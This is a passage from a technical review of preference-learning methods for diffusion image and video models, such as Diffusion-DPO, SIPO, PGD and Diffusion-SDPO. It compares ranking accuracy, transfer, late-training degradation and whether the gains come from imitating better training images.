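In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested language models with a different measure, counting how often a model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the dispreferred one. On one validation set, four widely used models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning did so for only 40 to 42 percent of pairs. Dividing log-probabilities by answer length, which removes a penalty on long answers, raised this to 53 or 54 percent.

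According to their theory, training to the optimum on exact preference data would have given much better rankings. Without length correction, the median ideal accuracy was 93 to 99 percent, depending on the model.

This ranking accuracy differs from the accuracy of the implicit reward, which measures how much log-probabilities have changed relative to the reference model. As in the earlier pixel-art example, training can narrow the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, so that the implicit reward orders the pair correctly, but still leave the dispreferred answer more probable.

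Chen and colleagues show how hard it is for DPO to correct a pair that starts in the wrong order. If the initial gap is c, DPO reverses the order only when the loss on that pair falls below −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, the loss must fall from 0.693 to below 0.127 when c = 20, and to below 0.007 when c = 50. When they trained Pythia 2.8B, fewer than 10 percent of the pairs that started in the wrong order had been corrected by the time validation loss was lowest.

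Their result therefore supports the claim that DPO loss can fall without producing correct rankings, but it does not reproduce Kang and colleagues' finding. Tests of implicit rewards in language models have been more favourable. Lin and colleagues found them about as accurate as separate reward models on held-out pairs from the training dataset. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports lower validation accuracy for implicit rewards than for separate reward models across three model sizes and four random seeds, even though both received the data in the same order. Neither result suggests that implicit rewards must be near chance, so the low figures for diffusion models need an explanation specific to those models or to how researchers tested them.

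Chen and colleagues also tracked ranking accuracy and win rate during training. Both rose at first, while the model's weights were close to the reference model's. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still falling. Kang and colleagues found that the win rate rose without a rise in ranking accuracy. Ranking and output quality can therefore improve separately, and results from a single checkpoint cannot show how the two are related during training.

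### Transfer to new users

A model that has learned how tastes vary should adapt to someone new from a few examples. Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, using Stable Cascade, another text-to-image model. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, takes four of a user's past comparisons and produces a vector describing that user. New layers pass this vector to the image generator. Training updates only those layers, using the Diffusion-DPO loss.

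The researchers divided Pick-a-Pic so that some users contributed no training data. For the final test, they drew 277 users seen in training and 192 unseen ones, and gave each user one new prompt. GPT-4o received four of each user's comparisons and judged which of two images that user would prefer. It judged each pair twice, with the image order swapped, and the researchers discarded inconsistent answers. In a check against real choices, GPT-4o was right 83 percent of the time.

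The personalised model beat the original Stable Cascade in 83 percent of comparisons for seen users and 78 percent for unseen users (76 percent in the paper's abstract). With so few users, the standard errors are at least 2 points for seen users and 3 for unseen users, so the 5-point difference could be due to chance. But the improvement clearly extends to people outside the training data.

It is unclear how much of the personalised model's win rate of about 78 percent over the original model comes from personalisation. Preference training may have improved the images for nearly everyone, in which case a model that did not use the user vector could have won about as often. Dang and colleagues show example images from ordinary Diffusion-DPO, but their win rates for real users compare only the personalised model and the original. A better control would generate images for each user with their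 own vector and with someone else's, then ask which they preferred.

In a test of whether the vectors identify users, a classifier placed the right person among its top 16 guesses 90 percent of the time for 300 users, compared with about 5 percent by chance. But the vectors come from prompts and images as well as choices, so the classifier may partly rely on the subjects people request. Someone who always asks for anime characters would be easy to identify even if their preferences between images were ordinary.

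An experiment with artificial users gives clearer evidence that the model can follow different preferences. Dang and colleagues relabelled the training pairs with three scores (CLIP, Aesthetic and HPSv2) and treated each score as a user. The table compares average results on PartiPrompts. The last row shows separate Diffusion-DPO models, each trained for one score.

| Model | CLIP | Aesthetic | HPSv2 |
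|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Cascade | 31.97 | 5.33 | 23.87 |
| Diffusion-DPO on the original labels | 32.48 | 5.46 | 25.96 |
| SFT with user labels | 32.26 | 5.56 | 25.78 |
| Personalised model | 32.66 | 5.92 | 27.51 |
| Separate models | 32.96 | 6.42 | 28.61 |

The personalised model scored higher than SFT even though both received the user label. When it was given user mixtures that were absent from training, each score rose as its weight increased. But all three artificial users appeared in training, and their preferences followed fixed rules. Real people are less consistent and may have tastes that no mixture of training users would capture.

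Evidence about new users' safety preferences is weaker. In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) built a dataset based on 1,000 simulated people with different ages, religions and health conditions. GPT-4.1-mini inferred which sensitive content each of them would accept. A model that generalised to new profiles might only have learned GPT-4.1-mini's assumptions about such people, so tests on these profiles cannot show that the model would generalise to real users.

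### Transfer to other fine-tuned models

A learned preference might also depend on the exact network it was trained in. Jiang and colleagues tested this by attaching their PGD modules to models other than the ones they had fine-tuned. The new model, or target, replaces the base model in the sampling formula for PGD or contrastive PGD, and the modules stay the same.

The table shows win rates against the original SDXL or SD1.5, averaged over six automatic scores and two sets of prompts. The SPO method trains additional reward models during preference training.

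| Target model | Alone (%) | With PGD (%) | With contrastive PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 50.0 | 70.3 | 70.8 |
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 65.2 | 74.8 | 71.2 |
| SDXL, MaPO | 60.8 | 73.6 | 71.9 |
| SDXL, SPO | 76.9 | 80.6 | 82.2 |
| SD1.5 | 50.0 | 63.7 | 68.8 |
| SD1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 63.8 | 66.1 | 71.6 |
| SD1.5, Diffusion-KTO | 69.9 | 73.4 | 70.6 |
| SD1.5, SPO | 61.0 | 66.2 | 71.7 |

The modules work outside the network for which Jiang and colleagues trained them. Every average improved, although some individual scores fell. With contrastive PGD on the Diffusion-DPO version of SDXL, for example, the CLIP win rate on Pick-a-Pic prompts dropped from 61.6 to 58.7 percent. The gain for the Diffusion-KTO version of SD1.5 was only 0.7 points.

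This is a mild test of transfer because the targets are fine-tuned versions of the same SDXL or SD1.5 and, according to Jiang and colleagues, were trained on the same preference datasets as the modules. If fine-tuning changes each network only slightly, a correction that suits one version should also suit the others. The module may also repeat changes that the target has already learned, much as a higher guidance weight would. Models fine-tuned for a different purpose, such as generating medical images or line drawings, would be a harder test.

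### How to separate the explanations

Kang and colleagues report accuracy only on validation pairs, so a result near 50 percent could mean either that the model memorised its training labels and failed to generalise, or that it never learned to rank even the training pairs.

A decisive experiment would measure both, along with a third set of pairs in which people preferred an image from the base model to one from the training dataset's generators. The implicit reward should tend to be higher for the generators' image if the trained model only imitates the dataset, but higher for the base model's image if it has learned a general preference. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the accuracy of the implicit reward.

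| Explanation | Training pairs | Unseen pairs | Unseen pairs in which people preferred the base model's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| General preference | Above chance | Above chance | Above chance |
| Overfitting | Well above chance | Near chance | Near chance |
| Imitation of better images | Near chance | Near chance | Below chance |

Several people should judge each pair so that researchers can separate clear preferences from close ones. Researchers should add the same noise to both images in a pair, average the results over many draws, and report them separately for each range of noise levels. For 5,000 pairs and 100 draws, this takes 2 million network evaluations, about as many as generating 20,000 images in 50 steps each with guidance.

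Researchers should also repeat the measurements throughout training and plot them against distance from the reference model, as Chen and colleagues did, alongside win rates from human judges. If accuracy on unseen pairs and win rate rise together and later diverge, the model may have first learned a general preference and then overfitted. If win rate rises from the start while accuracy stays near chance on all ordinary pairs, imitation is the more likely explanation.

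## What happens when training runs longer, and which remedies help

A model that learns shared preferences first and individual labels later should improve on new prompts for a while and then get worse. Scores in long Diffusion-DPO runs do rise and then fall, but the fall begins at very different times and ranges from slight to catastrophic. Overfitting is only one possible cause. Researchers have tried several remedies, each changing a different part of training, and the results help narrow down the cause.

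### How scores change over long runs

Wang and colleagues trained SD1.5 with the public Diffusion-DPO code for up to 20,000 steps, ten times the default, and scored its images every 2,000 steps. The table gives average scores at some of these points. The row for zero steps comes from a separate table in the same paper, so comparisons with it are rough.

| Training steps | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
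|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.75 | 26.84 | 0.106 | 5.539 |
| 2,000 | 21.00 | 27.17 | 0.258 | 5.632 |
| 6,000 | 21.08 | 27.28 | 0.332 | 5.621 |
| 10,000 | 21.15 | 27.35 | 0.354 | 5.672 |
| 14,000 | 21.19 | 27.37 | 0.398 | 5.665 |
| 18,000 | 21.10 | 27.22 | 0.368 | 5.644 |
| 20,000 | 21.05 | 27.10 | 0.321 | 5.626 |

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward peaked at 14,000 steps, and the aesthetic score peaked at 10,000. All four fell at each of the last three checkpoints, so the decline is probably real, although Wang and colleagues give no error bars.

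The decline was late and partial. With the usual batch of 2,048 pairs, the model would have gone through Pick-a-Pic v2 about 32 times by the peak at 14,000 steps and 46 times by the end at 20,000. At the end, it still had between half and three quarters of its peak improvement over SD1.5. HPSv2 and the aesthetic score were slightly lower than at 2,000 steps, but PickScore and ImageReward were still higher.

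Quality deteriorated sooner when Fu and colleagues extended Diffusion-DPO training on SD1.5. PickScore and HPSv2 rose early, then levelled off or fell. Sample images became oversaturated and developed odd textures within 2,000 steps, when the scores in Wang and colleagues' run were still rising.

In *SIPO*, Yang and colleagues also trained SD1.5 and saw both scores fluctuate, then drop noticeably after about 4,000 steps. Images from that stage had poorer colour and often showed halos. At the batch size they list, 4,000 steps cover about 4.1 million pairs. The run by Wang and colleagues was still improving after about 28 million pairs, again assuming the usual batch size, so the number of passes over the data alone cannot determine when the decline begins.

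The worst case is CogVideoX-2B, a text-to-video model that Yang and colleagues trained on 10,000 preference pairs and scored on VBench, a benchmark of video quality and agreement with the prompt. Its total score rose from 80.91 to 81.16 after 500 steps of Diffusion-DPO, then fell to 67.28 by 1,000 steps. By then the model had trained on each pair about 51 times, only slightly more often than SD1.5 had in the 20,000-step run.

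### A collapse with clean labels

Jiang and colleagues ran an experiment simple enough to show a model's whole output. The data were eight well-separated clusters of points, alternately labelled preferred and dispreferred. After the model had learned all eight, they trained it with Diffusion-DPO on random pairs, with β set to 0.5, 1 or 3.

As training continued, the samples became unevenly distributed and the model collapsed to varying degrees. With SFT, the samples moved to the four preferred clusters, which is the ideal result.

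Neither labelling errors nor a large gap between the data and the model's output can explain this collapse, because every label was correct and the pairs came from the distribution the model had already learned. Jiang and colleagues call the failure overfitting, but they did not test whether the model ranked new pairs less accurately than training pairs. New pairs from the same clusters would closely resemble the training pairs, so there is little reason to expect a difference.

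The experiment's preference data allow the margin to grow without limit. Every point in a preferred cluster is preferred to every point in a dispreferred one, so no two pairs conflict.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model collapses because a large β lowers the probability of both preferred and dispreferred points. However, they define the plotted quantities as negative log-likelihoods and report that both decrease, which would mean that both probabilities rose. Their explanation fits only if the plot shows log-likelihoods instead. The collapse is visible in the samples either way.

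### What each cause predicts

The long runs and the toy experiment suggest five possible causes, which predict different responses to changes in training.

| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Overfitting to the pairs | The loss keeps falling on training pairs but rises on held-out pairs |
| Steps that are too large | A lower learning rate prevents the decline, even with as many passes over the data |
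| Unstable updates at some noise levels | Leaving out those levels prevents the decline |
| Training images unlike the model's own | Training on new images from the model prevents the decline |
| The push away from dispreferred images | Errors also rise on preferred images, and weakening the push prevents the decline |

The causes can also combine. A large step, for example, can turn a slightly harmful push into serious damage.

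### Weakening the push on dispreferred images

Diffusion-SDPO tests the last cause most directly. It reduces the dispreferred image's gradient when that gradient would make the model worse at denoising the preferred image. On SD1.5, Fu and colleagues set the safety allowance μ to 0.9. With this setting, the dispreferred image's gradient keeps only about a tenth of its normal weight when the network makes nearly the same errors on both images.

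The table compares several ways of protecting the preferred image, using prompts from HPDv2. DPOP, a method from language modelling, is also designed to keep preferred outputs from getting worse. The scores shown are the reported values multiplied by 100 to match the scale used above.

| Training method on SD1.5 | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 27.43 |
| MaPO | 21.24 | 27.60 |
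| DPOP | 21.44 | 27.80 |
| Diffusion-SDPO with a fixed weight | 21.58 | 28.03 |
| Diffusion-SDPO | 21.74 | 28.27 |
| Diffusion-SDPO with full gradients | 21.76 | 28.28 |

A fixed weight on the dispreferred gradient gave about two thirds of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from weakening that gradient rather than from adjusting the weight for each pair. Calculating the weight from the full gradients made each training step 72 percent slower and barely changed the scores.

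With the safeguard, denoising errors fell on both images instead of rising, and the gap between the two errors still widened. In the extended runs, the scores kept improving, then levelled off above those of ordinary Diffusion-DPO.

The safeguard helped more when the original loss pushed harder. Fu and colleagues added it to three methods and compared each with its original version. Averaged over five automatic scores, the safeguarded version won 67.9 percent of comparisons for Diffusion-DPO and 68.9 percent for DMPO, but only 52.0 percent for DSPO. On SD1.5, DSPO is almost the same as SFT, so its loss has very little push for the safeguard to weaken.

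These results support the idea that the push causes damage, but they do not rule out overfitting, because weakening the push also gives the model less opportunity to fit individual labels.

DMPO uses soft labels, which treat a recorded choice as probable rather than certain, so its margin has a finite target. Its PickScore was still the same as Diffusion-DPO's, at 21.31, and the error on preferred images still drifted upward. This suggests that the unlimited margin is not the main problem, since a finite target should otherwise have helped considerably.

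The push can also limit a model's improvement without visibly damaging it. Fu and colleagues trained Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images, on about 33,000 pairs. Ordinary DPO raised the model's HPSv2 score only from 29.86 to 29.97, while the safeguarded version raised it to 30.82.

### Leaving out unstable noise levels

Yang and colleagues and Kang and colleagues both shift training towards high noise, but their recommendations can seem to contradict each other because they use "early" in opposite senses. Yang and colleagues warn against training on early timesteps, meaning small values of t, when the image is nearly clean. Kang and colleagues recommend more training on early timesteps, meaning the first steps of image generation, when the image is mostly noise.

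Yang and colleagues tested the effect of low noise levels by tracking the implicit rewards of preferred and dispreferred images during three versions of Diffusion-DPO training on SD1.5. When training included all noise levels, both rewards fluctuated and fell, and the margin between them stayed small. This matches the rising errors that Fu and colleagues found.

When training used only noise levels from 60 to 1,000, the rewards became steadier and the margin grew, but both rewards still fell. Low noise levels therefore seem to explain much of the instability but not why the model gets worse at denoising preferred images.

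In the third version, Yang and colleagues kept recalculating the ratio of the model's step probabilities to those of forward noising. They skipped noise levels where the ratio was below 0.9 and used it to weight the rest. The reward of preferred images then rose while that of dispreferred images fell.

Besides removing unstable noise levels, this third change probably also puts less weight on images that the model has already become bad at denoising, because the ratio tends to fall as the model's denoising error grows. That would limit the push on dispreferred images, much as Diffusion-SDPO does.

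They developed this into two methods, DPO-C&M, which uses the ratio to clip and mask updates, and SIPO, which also uses it to rescale the margin. The text says DPO-C&M masks low-ratio updates, but the printed formula would reduce their weight only slightly. On Pick-a-Pic test prompts, PickScore was 20.97 for Diffusion-DPO, 21.57 for DPO-C&M and 21.68 for SIPO. HPSv2, again multiplied by 100, was 26.56, 27.44 and 27.83. Masking and clipping thus gave most of the improvement, although β also differed, at 5 for Diffusion-DPO and 1 for the other two.

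When Yang and colleagues generated five images per prompt and kept the best, DPO-C&M largely lost its advantage over Diffusion-DPO on these two scores. PickScore was 21.88 for DPO-C&M and 21.89 for Diffusion-DPO, and HPSv2 was 27.49 and 27.53 respectively. This may be because DPO-C&M prevents bad images more than it improves the best ones.

On CogVideoX-2B, DPO-C&M and SIPO both avoided the collapse. After 1,000 steps on the same 10,000 pairs, they scored 81.46 and 81.68, compared with 67.28 for Diffusion-DPO. Seeing each pair about 51 times was therefore not enough to ruin the model. Both methods also used a β of 0.02 rather than 2, which should have let the model move further from the reference.

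### Training on the model's own output

If the mismatch between the training images and the model's output causes the decline, training on new images from the model should help. Yang and colleagues tested this over ten rounds of video training. In each round, the model generated pairs of outputs for 3,000 prompts, a fixed reward model ranked them, and training made 20 passes over the ranked pairs.

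Diffusion-DPO still deteriorated from round to round, while SIPO stayed stable or improved slightly and ended with a win rate more than 15 percent higher. Performance can therefore decline even without old data from other models, which agrees with the result from the eight clusters.

The test does not show that off-policy data is harmless. The model could still move away from each round's data during the 20 passes over it, and it could learn to exploit errors in the fixed reward model. Yang and colleagues mention both explanations. They also found that Diffusion-DPO degraded SD1.5 when the training images were far better than SD1.5 could generate. Importance weighting prevented this degradation but did not clearly improve the model.

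### Step size and moving reference models

Kang and colleagues varied the learning rate, β and the reference model separately. They trained SD1.5 for 1,000 steps and measured win rates against the base model on Pick-a-Pic test prompts. The table shows the average win rate across PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP, the aesthetic score and ImageReward.

| Change to Diffusion-DPO | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|
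| None | 69.38 |
| Learning rate five times higher | 24.37 |
| β five times lower | 69.46 |
| Reference model updated, but reset to the base model if it moves too far | 69.58 |
| More training at high noise | 67.82 |
| Reference model updated, but frozen if it moves too far | 76.84 |
| Frozen updates and more training at high noise | 76.95 |
| Full method, which also gives high noise more weight in the loss | 78.83 |

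The higher learning rate made the model much worse than the base model. With a batch size of 2,048, training had made only a little over two passes through the data, so the model had little opportunity to memorise individual pairs. Too high a learning rate can evidently ruin a model long before repeated data is a plausible cause.

Learning rates are hard to compare between papers because some report a base rate that the training code multiplies by the batch size. For example, a base rate of 10⁻⁸ becomes about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with a batch of 2,048 pairs. This may be one reason similar numbers of steps had such different effects in different laboratories.

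The effect of β also depends on the experiment. In Kang and colleagues' runs, reducing β fivefold made almost no difference. Yang and colleagues found that very small values lowered the HPSv2 score far below the base model's. Their results were best near β = 1 and slightly worse at β = 10. In the eight-cluster experiment, the problems occurred when β was large. These results need not conflict, because a larger β can make training more cautious or increase the step size, depending on the optimiser.

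Most of the improvement in Kang and colleagues' method came from replacing the reference model with the current model every 32, 64 or 128 training steps. Each replacement returns every margin to zero and every sigmoid factor to ½, so pairs that the model had already learned influence it again. If each stage reached the DPO optimum, n replacements would have the same effect as dividing β by about n.

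Updating the reference frequently without a limit caused the model to degenerate. Kang and colleagues therefore estimated how far the reference had moved from the original model by comparing the two models' denoising errors on a few preferred training images. They stopped updating the reference when the difference exceeded 0.005.

This remedy lets the model move further from its starting point, so distance from the base model cannot be harmful in itself. The model seems able to move a long way if something keeps it from getting worse at denoising preferred images. The freezing rule does this only indirectly, because it applies to the reference rather than to the model in training. It also reacts when denoising improves, as well as when it gets worse.

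As with Diffusion-SDPO, the benefit was smaller for methods other than Diffusion-DPO. The full method raised Diffusion-DPO's average win rate by 9.5 percentage points, but raised Diffusion-KTO's by only 1.1 and DSPO's by 0.6.

Kang and colleagues found that training more often at high noise reduced the win rate on its own. Adding larger weights at high noise on top of the other two changes raised it by 1.9 points, but they did not test the weights alone. These weights also increase the effective β at high noise, so the result does not show whether the extra learning or the tighter constraint helped. All these runs lasted only 1,000 steps, so they provide little evidence about a decline that begins at 14,000.

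### Lighter training with stronger guidance

During sampling, PGD amplifies the change made by fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model itself can change less. Jiang and colleagues present this as a form of early stopping, but the models behind their main PGD results were trained for the full 2,000 steps. Training was lighter mainly because the learning rate was lower. They calculate an effective rate of 9.6 × 10⁻⁷, while the original Diffusion-DPO model's was about 21 times that, at 2.048 × 10⁻⁵. The PGD results are therefore evidence about smaller steps at least as much as about earlier stopping.

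PGD's average win rate was higher than the released Diffusion-DPO model's on SDXL but about the same on SD1.5. Jiang and colleagues also report that on SDXL, with suitable guidance weights, PGD gave a better combination of reward, diversity and similarity to the base model's images.

Stronger guidance can bring the collapse back. In the eight-cluster experiment, Jiang and colleagues kept one Diffusion-DPO model fixed and varied the guidance weight w. At w = 3, many more samples fell in the preferred clusters and the overall distribution stayed intact. At w = 10, the samples were as concentrated as those of a badly overtrained model. A lightly trained model can therefore contain a weaker form of the same harmful change, which strong guidance can amplify until it is visible.

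Diffusion-NPO also acts during sampling, by using a second model for the unprompted prediction. Wang and colleagues combined each of their ten long-trained models with a negative model that had trained for 2,000 steps. This raised every score at every training length and reduced the late decline. Between 14,000 and 20,000 steps, ImageReward fell by 0.077 without the negative model and by 0.016 with it, while PickScore fell by 0.14 without it and by 0.08 with it. Part of the late decline can therefore be reversed without changing the model's prompted predictions.

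Wang and colleagues argue that extra Diffusion-DPO training cannot replace a negative model. A Diffusion-DPO model combined with a negative model, each trained for 2,000 steps, beat Diffusion-DPO alone at every training length tested on PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. But the combination's ImageReward was 0.309, lower than the 0.321 that Diffusion-DPO alone still had after 20,000 steps.

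### Rewarding variety

Training might also fail because the model concentrates on too few kinds of image. Shekhar, Singh and Zhang (2024), in *SEE-DPO*, add a reward for entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability. The optimal model becomes

p*(x|c) ∝ p_ref(x|c)^(1/(1+γ)) · exp( r(c, x) / (β(1 + γ)) )

where γ sets the strength of the entropy reward. With γ = 3, the value they use for Diffusion-DPO, an image that is sixteen times as likely as another under the reference model becomes only twice as likely, before the reward has any effect. This allows more variety, but it also makes rare faults more common unless the reward counts against them.

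In the Diffusion-DPO version of the loss, the margin becomes

−βT [ (1 + γ)(e_w − e_l) − (e_ref,w − e_ref,l) ]

where e_w and e_l are the model's errors on the preferred and dispreferred images, and the terms marked "ref" are the reference model's. At γ = 0 this is the ordinary margin.

At larger values, the margin no longer starts at zero. Suppose βT = 2000, γ = 3, and the initial errors are 0.101 on the preferred image and 0.100 on the dispreferred one. The initial margin is −6 and the sigmoid factor is 0.998, whereas with the errors swapped the factor would be 0.002. Besides changing diversity, the method would therefore make training concentrate at first on pairs in which the preferred image is harder to denoise, whether or not those pairs are informative.

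Adding the entropy term to Diffusion-DPO raised ImageReward from 0.139 to 0.333 and PickScore from 20.79 to 21.01 on 500 Pick-a-Pic validation prompts. Shekhar and colleagues tuned both β and γ for their version but used default settings for the original, which may account for some of the difference.

Their results do not suggest that Diffusion-DPO needed more variety, since preference training barely changed how much the images varied. They generated ten further images for each prompt and measured how much the pixels differed from those of a first image. The root-mean-square difference was 0.375 for the base model, SD1.5, and 0.374 for Diffusion-DPO. Adding the entropy term raised it to 0.430.

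D3PO, which trains the model on its own images, had a root-mean-square difference of only 0.246, which the entropy term raised to 0.305. Shekhar and colleagues also saw D3PO over-optimise, with its reward rising as its images got worse. SPO became stuck at low rewards. They report no such early failure in Diffusion-DPO, and suggest that its much larger dataset of over 800,000 examples prevented it. Loss of diversity therefore explains D3PO's failure better than it explains Diffusion-DPO's decline.

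### Is the late decline overfitting?

Judging by which remedies help, the sudden collapses seem to come mainly from large update steps and the push away from dispreferred images, and low noise levels add instability. A fivefold increase in learning rate ruined one model within about two passes through the data, while CogVideoX-2B survived 51 passes under a modified loss. Both results would be unlikely if repeating the pairs were the main cause.

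The slow decline in Wang and colleagues' run is more likely to be overfitting, since it began only after many passes over the data. Copying of training images is still an unlikely cause, because by 20,000 steps each preferred image had appeared about 170 times on average, far less often than the faces that Bonnaire and colleagues' models copied. Fitting of individual labels could begin much sooner than copying. But the push on dispreferred images could also lower the scores gradually, so the scores alone can't distinguish it from overfitting.

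In Yang and colleagues' own runs, the Diffusion-DPO loss became unstable and rose late in training. They attribute the decline in these runs to overfitting and reward hacking, but a rising training loss is better evidence of unstable optimisation, because an overfitted model should continue to improve on its training pairs.

None of these studies compares training pairs with held-out pairs over a long run. Wang and colleagues report only the scores of generated images. Fu and colleagues track denoising errors during training, but not on held-out pairs. Kang and colleagues measure accuracy only on held-out pairs, and only for finished models.

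Measuring the loss on training pairs and held-out pairs at each of Wang and colleagues' ten checkpoints would distinguish the main possibilities. If the loss fell on training pairs but rose on held-out pairs after 14,000 steps, the model was overfitting. If it rose on both, training had become unstable. It could also fall on both while the images got worse, as happened with the output of Chen and colleagues' language models. The model would then still be getting better at predicting preferences, and the problem would be how the loss turns those predictions into images.

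## Whether the gain comes from the comparisons or from better images

Most published gains come from training SD1.5 on Pick-a-Pic, whose images are generally better than those SD1.5 produces. A model could improve a great deal just by imitating the dataset's images, so a high win rate on new prompts would be weak evidence that it had learned a preference. Comparing it with a model trained by SFT on the preferred images is one way to check, because SFT can only teach imitation.

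### Imitation on a weak base model

Kang and colleagues trained SD1.5 for 1,000 steps with SFT, with Diffusion-DPO, and with their modified Diffusion-DPO. The table gives win rates against the base model on Pick-a-Pic test prompts.

| Score | SFT (%) | Diffusion-DPO (%) | Modified Diffusion-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 79.96 | 80.40 | 89.96 |
| CLIP | 59.28 | 60.96 | 64.56 |
| HPSv2 | 84.16 | 72.04 | 83.84 |
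| ImageReward | 78.00 | 69.16 | 77.76 |
| Aesthetic | 82.36 | 64.36 | 78.04 |
| Average | 76.75 | 69.38 | 78.83 |

SFT beat ordinary Diffusion-DPO by about 7 points on average, and by a similar amount on PartiPrompts and HPDv2 prompts. Its largest lead was on the aesthetic score, which is calculated without the prompt. Excluding that score reduces the lead from 7.4 to 4.7 points. Diffusion-DPO led by 0.4 to 2.6 points on PickScore and CLIP across all three sets of prompts. Since PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic choices, this pattern suggests that SFT mostly teaches the model the look of the training images, while the comparisons add a little about what people chose.

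The gap may also reflect how much each method changed the model. Kang and colleagues observe that Diffusion-DPO tends to change the base model's images only subtly. Their modified version can move further from the base model, and it beat SFT by 10 points on PickScore and 2 points on average. It also ranked unseen pairs much better than SFT did. Comparisons can therefore help on SD1.5, even though ordinary Diffusion-DPO shows little sign of it.

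Other results on SD1.5 suggest that the gain comes from imitation. The SD1.5 version of DSPO, which is almost the same as SFT, averaged 76.92 percent in the same experiment, within 0.2 points of SFT. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) trains on demonstration images with no labelled dispreferred ones. It reports that its images score higher on PickScore than those of leading methods more than 70 percent of the time.

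*ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight in the Diffusion-DPO loss to the regions and noise levels where a pair's two images differ most. Its SD1.5 runs start after SFT on the preferred images. This SFT accounts for 64 percent of ToPO's total PickScore gain over SD1.5 and 77 percent of its ImageReward gain. With uniform weights, which leave ordinary Diffusion-DPO plus one small extra term, preference training raised PickScore only from 21.18 to 21.24. ImageReward rose more, from 0.64 to 0.77.

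### The same data on a stronger model

SDXL is a harder test of the imitation view because it generated some of Pick-a-Pic's images and the rest came mostly from weaker models. *SUDO* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with the released Diffusion-DPO models on both base models. The table gives win rates on Pick-a-Pic validation prompts.

| Score | SD1.5, SFT (%) | SD1.5, Diffusion-DPO (%) | SDXL, SFT (%) | SDXL, Diffusion-DPO (%) |
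|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 75.0 | 73.8 | 19.4 | 72.6 |
| CLIP | 60.4 | 60.0 | 47.0 | 63.0 |
| HPSv2 | 90.2 | 71.8 | 44.6 | 79.8 |
| ImageReward | 80.0 | 61.0 | 42.4 | 69.8 |
| Aesthetic | 77.2 | 60.0 | 31.8 | 47.2 |
| Average | 76.6 | 65.3 | 37.0 | 66.5 |

SFT made SDXL worse on all five scores, while Diffusion-DPO improved it on four. *InPO* (2025) also found that SFT significantly degraded SDXL, and attributed this to Pick-a-Pic, whose images are worse than SDXL's own.

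The reversal also appears on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image has the right objects, colours and positions. Xu and colleagues report that SFT raised SD1.5's average from 0.438 to 0.488 but lowered SDXL's from 0.578 to 0.546. Diffusion-DPO raised both, to 0.459 for SD1.5 and 0.592 for SDXL. So on SD1.5, SFT improved the content of images as well as their style. Xu and colleagues tested released models, so these papers may have evaluated some of the same ones.

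If Diffusion-DPO worked mainly by imitating the preferred images, it should have damaged SDXL too. Its gain there must come from the difference between the preferred and dispreferred images. But that difference may reflect which model made the images rather than a preference about content. If people usually chose SDXL's images over those from Stable Diffusion 2.1, training could push SDXL further from the weaker model's style without teaching it why people disliked those images.

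Results on FLUX.1-dev, a more recent model, are less clear. In *SIPO*, Yang and colleagues used an object detector to label 5,000 image pairs by how well each image matched its prompt, and used the high-scoring images for SFT. The base model scored 0.82 on GenEval, SFT 0.83, Diffusion-DPO 0.82 and SIPO 0.85. Neither SFT nor Diffusion-DPO helped much, but training on the pairs with SIPO's stabilised loss did improve the score, mainly in placing objects correctly.

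### Training on images the model cannot make

Yang and colleagues trained SD1.5 on a human preference dataset from the company Rapidata, which contains 700,000 labelled images from stronger generators such as Flux and DALL·E 3. SD1.5 can hardly produce such images. If better training images were enough, these much better ones should have helped more, but plain Diffusion-DPO lowered the model's HPSv2 result, and the margin stayed small and unsteady.

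Importance weighting stopped the decline but did not clearly raise HPSv2. The implicit reward now rose for preferred images and fell for dispreferred ones, so the model learned to separate the two sets, but it did not learn to generate better images.

This result counts against a simple version of the imitation view, in which any loss that includes good images benefits from them. It is weaker evidence about SFT. When both images in a pair are far better than the model's own, they share much of what makes them better. Diffusion-DPO largely cancels these shared qualities, whereas SFT would train on them directly. The experiment compared Diffusion-DPO only with its weighted version, so SFT on the same images might still have improved SD1.5.

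To vary data quality, Jiang and colleagues trained SDXL on all of HPDv3 and on a subset in which both images of every pair came from a strong source, such as Flux, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion 3, SDXL or real photographs. The table shows average scores, with ImageReward (IR) as the second measure.

| Method | HPSv3, subset | HPSv3, full set | IR, subset | IR, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, no training | 7.08 | 7.08 | 0.658 | 0.658 |
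| Diffusion-DPO | 8.03 | 8.26 | 0.823 | 0.918 |
| PGD | 9.46 | 10.07 | 0.874 | 1.063 |
| Contrastive PGD | 10.05 | 9.24 | 1.031 | 1.143 |

Diffusion-DPO did better on all six scores with the full set than with the subset, although the full set includes many weaker images. A weak image can be useful to a comparison loss as the dispreferred image in a pair. Contrastive PGD did better with the subset on three scores and with the full set on the other three.

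The full set also has more pairs, which Jiang and colleagues think partly explains its advantage. Training on a random sample of the full set, the same size as the subset, would separate the effect of quality from that of quantity. HPSv3 was also trained on HPDv3, so its scores may favour models trained on that dataset.

### How few pairs are enough

The filtering method FiFA, from Yang, Kim and colleagues, keeps only 5,000 of Pick-a-Pic v2's roughly 850,000 pairs. It gives each pair the score

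|PickScore difference| + 0.5 · (prompt quality) + 0.5 · log(distance to a neighbouring prompt)

and keeps the highest-scoring pairs, normally with at most five per prompt. A language model, GPT-3.5, grades prompt quality from 0 to 10, with lower grades for unclear or harmful prompts. The last term favours prompts unlike the others.

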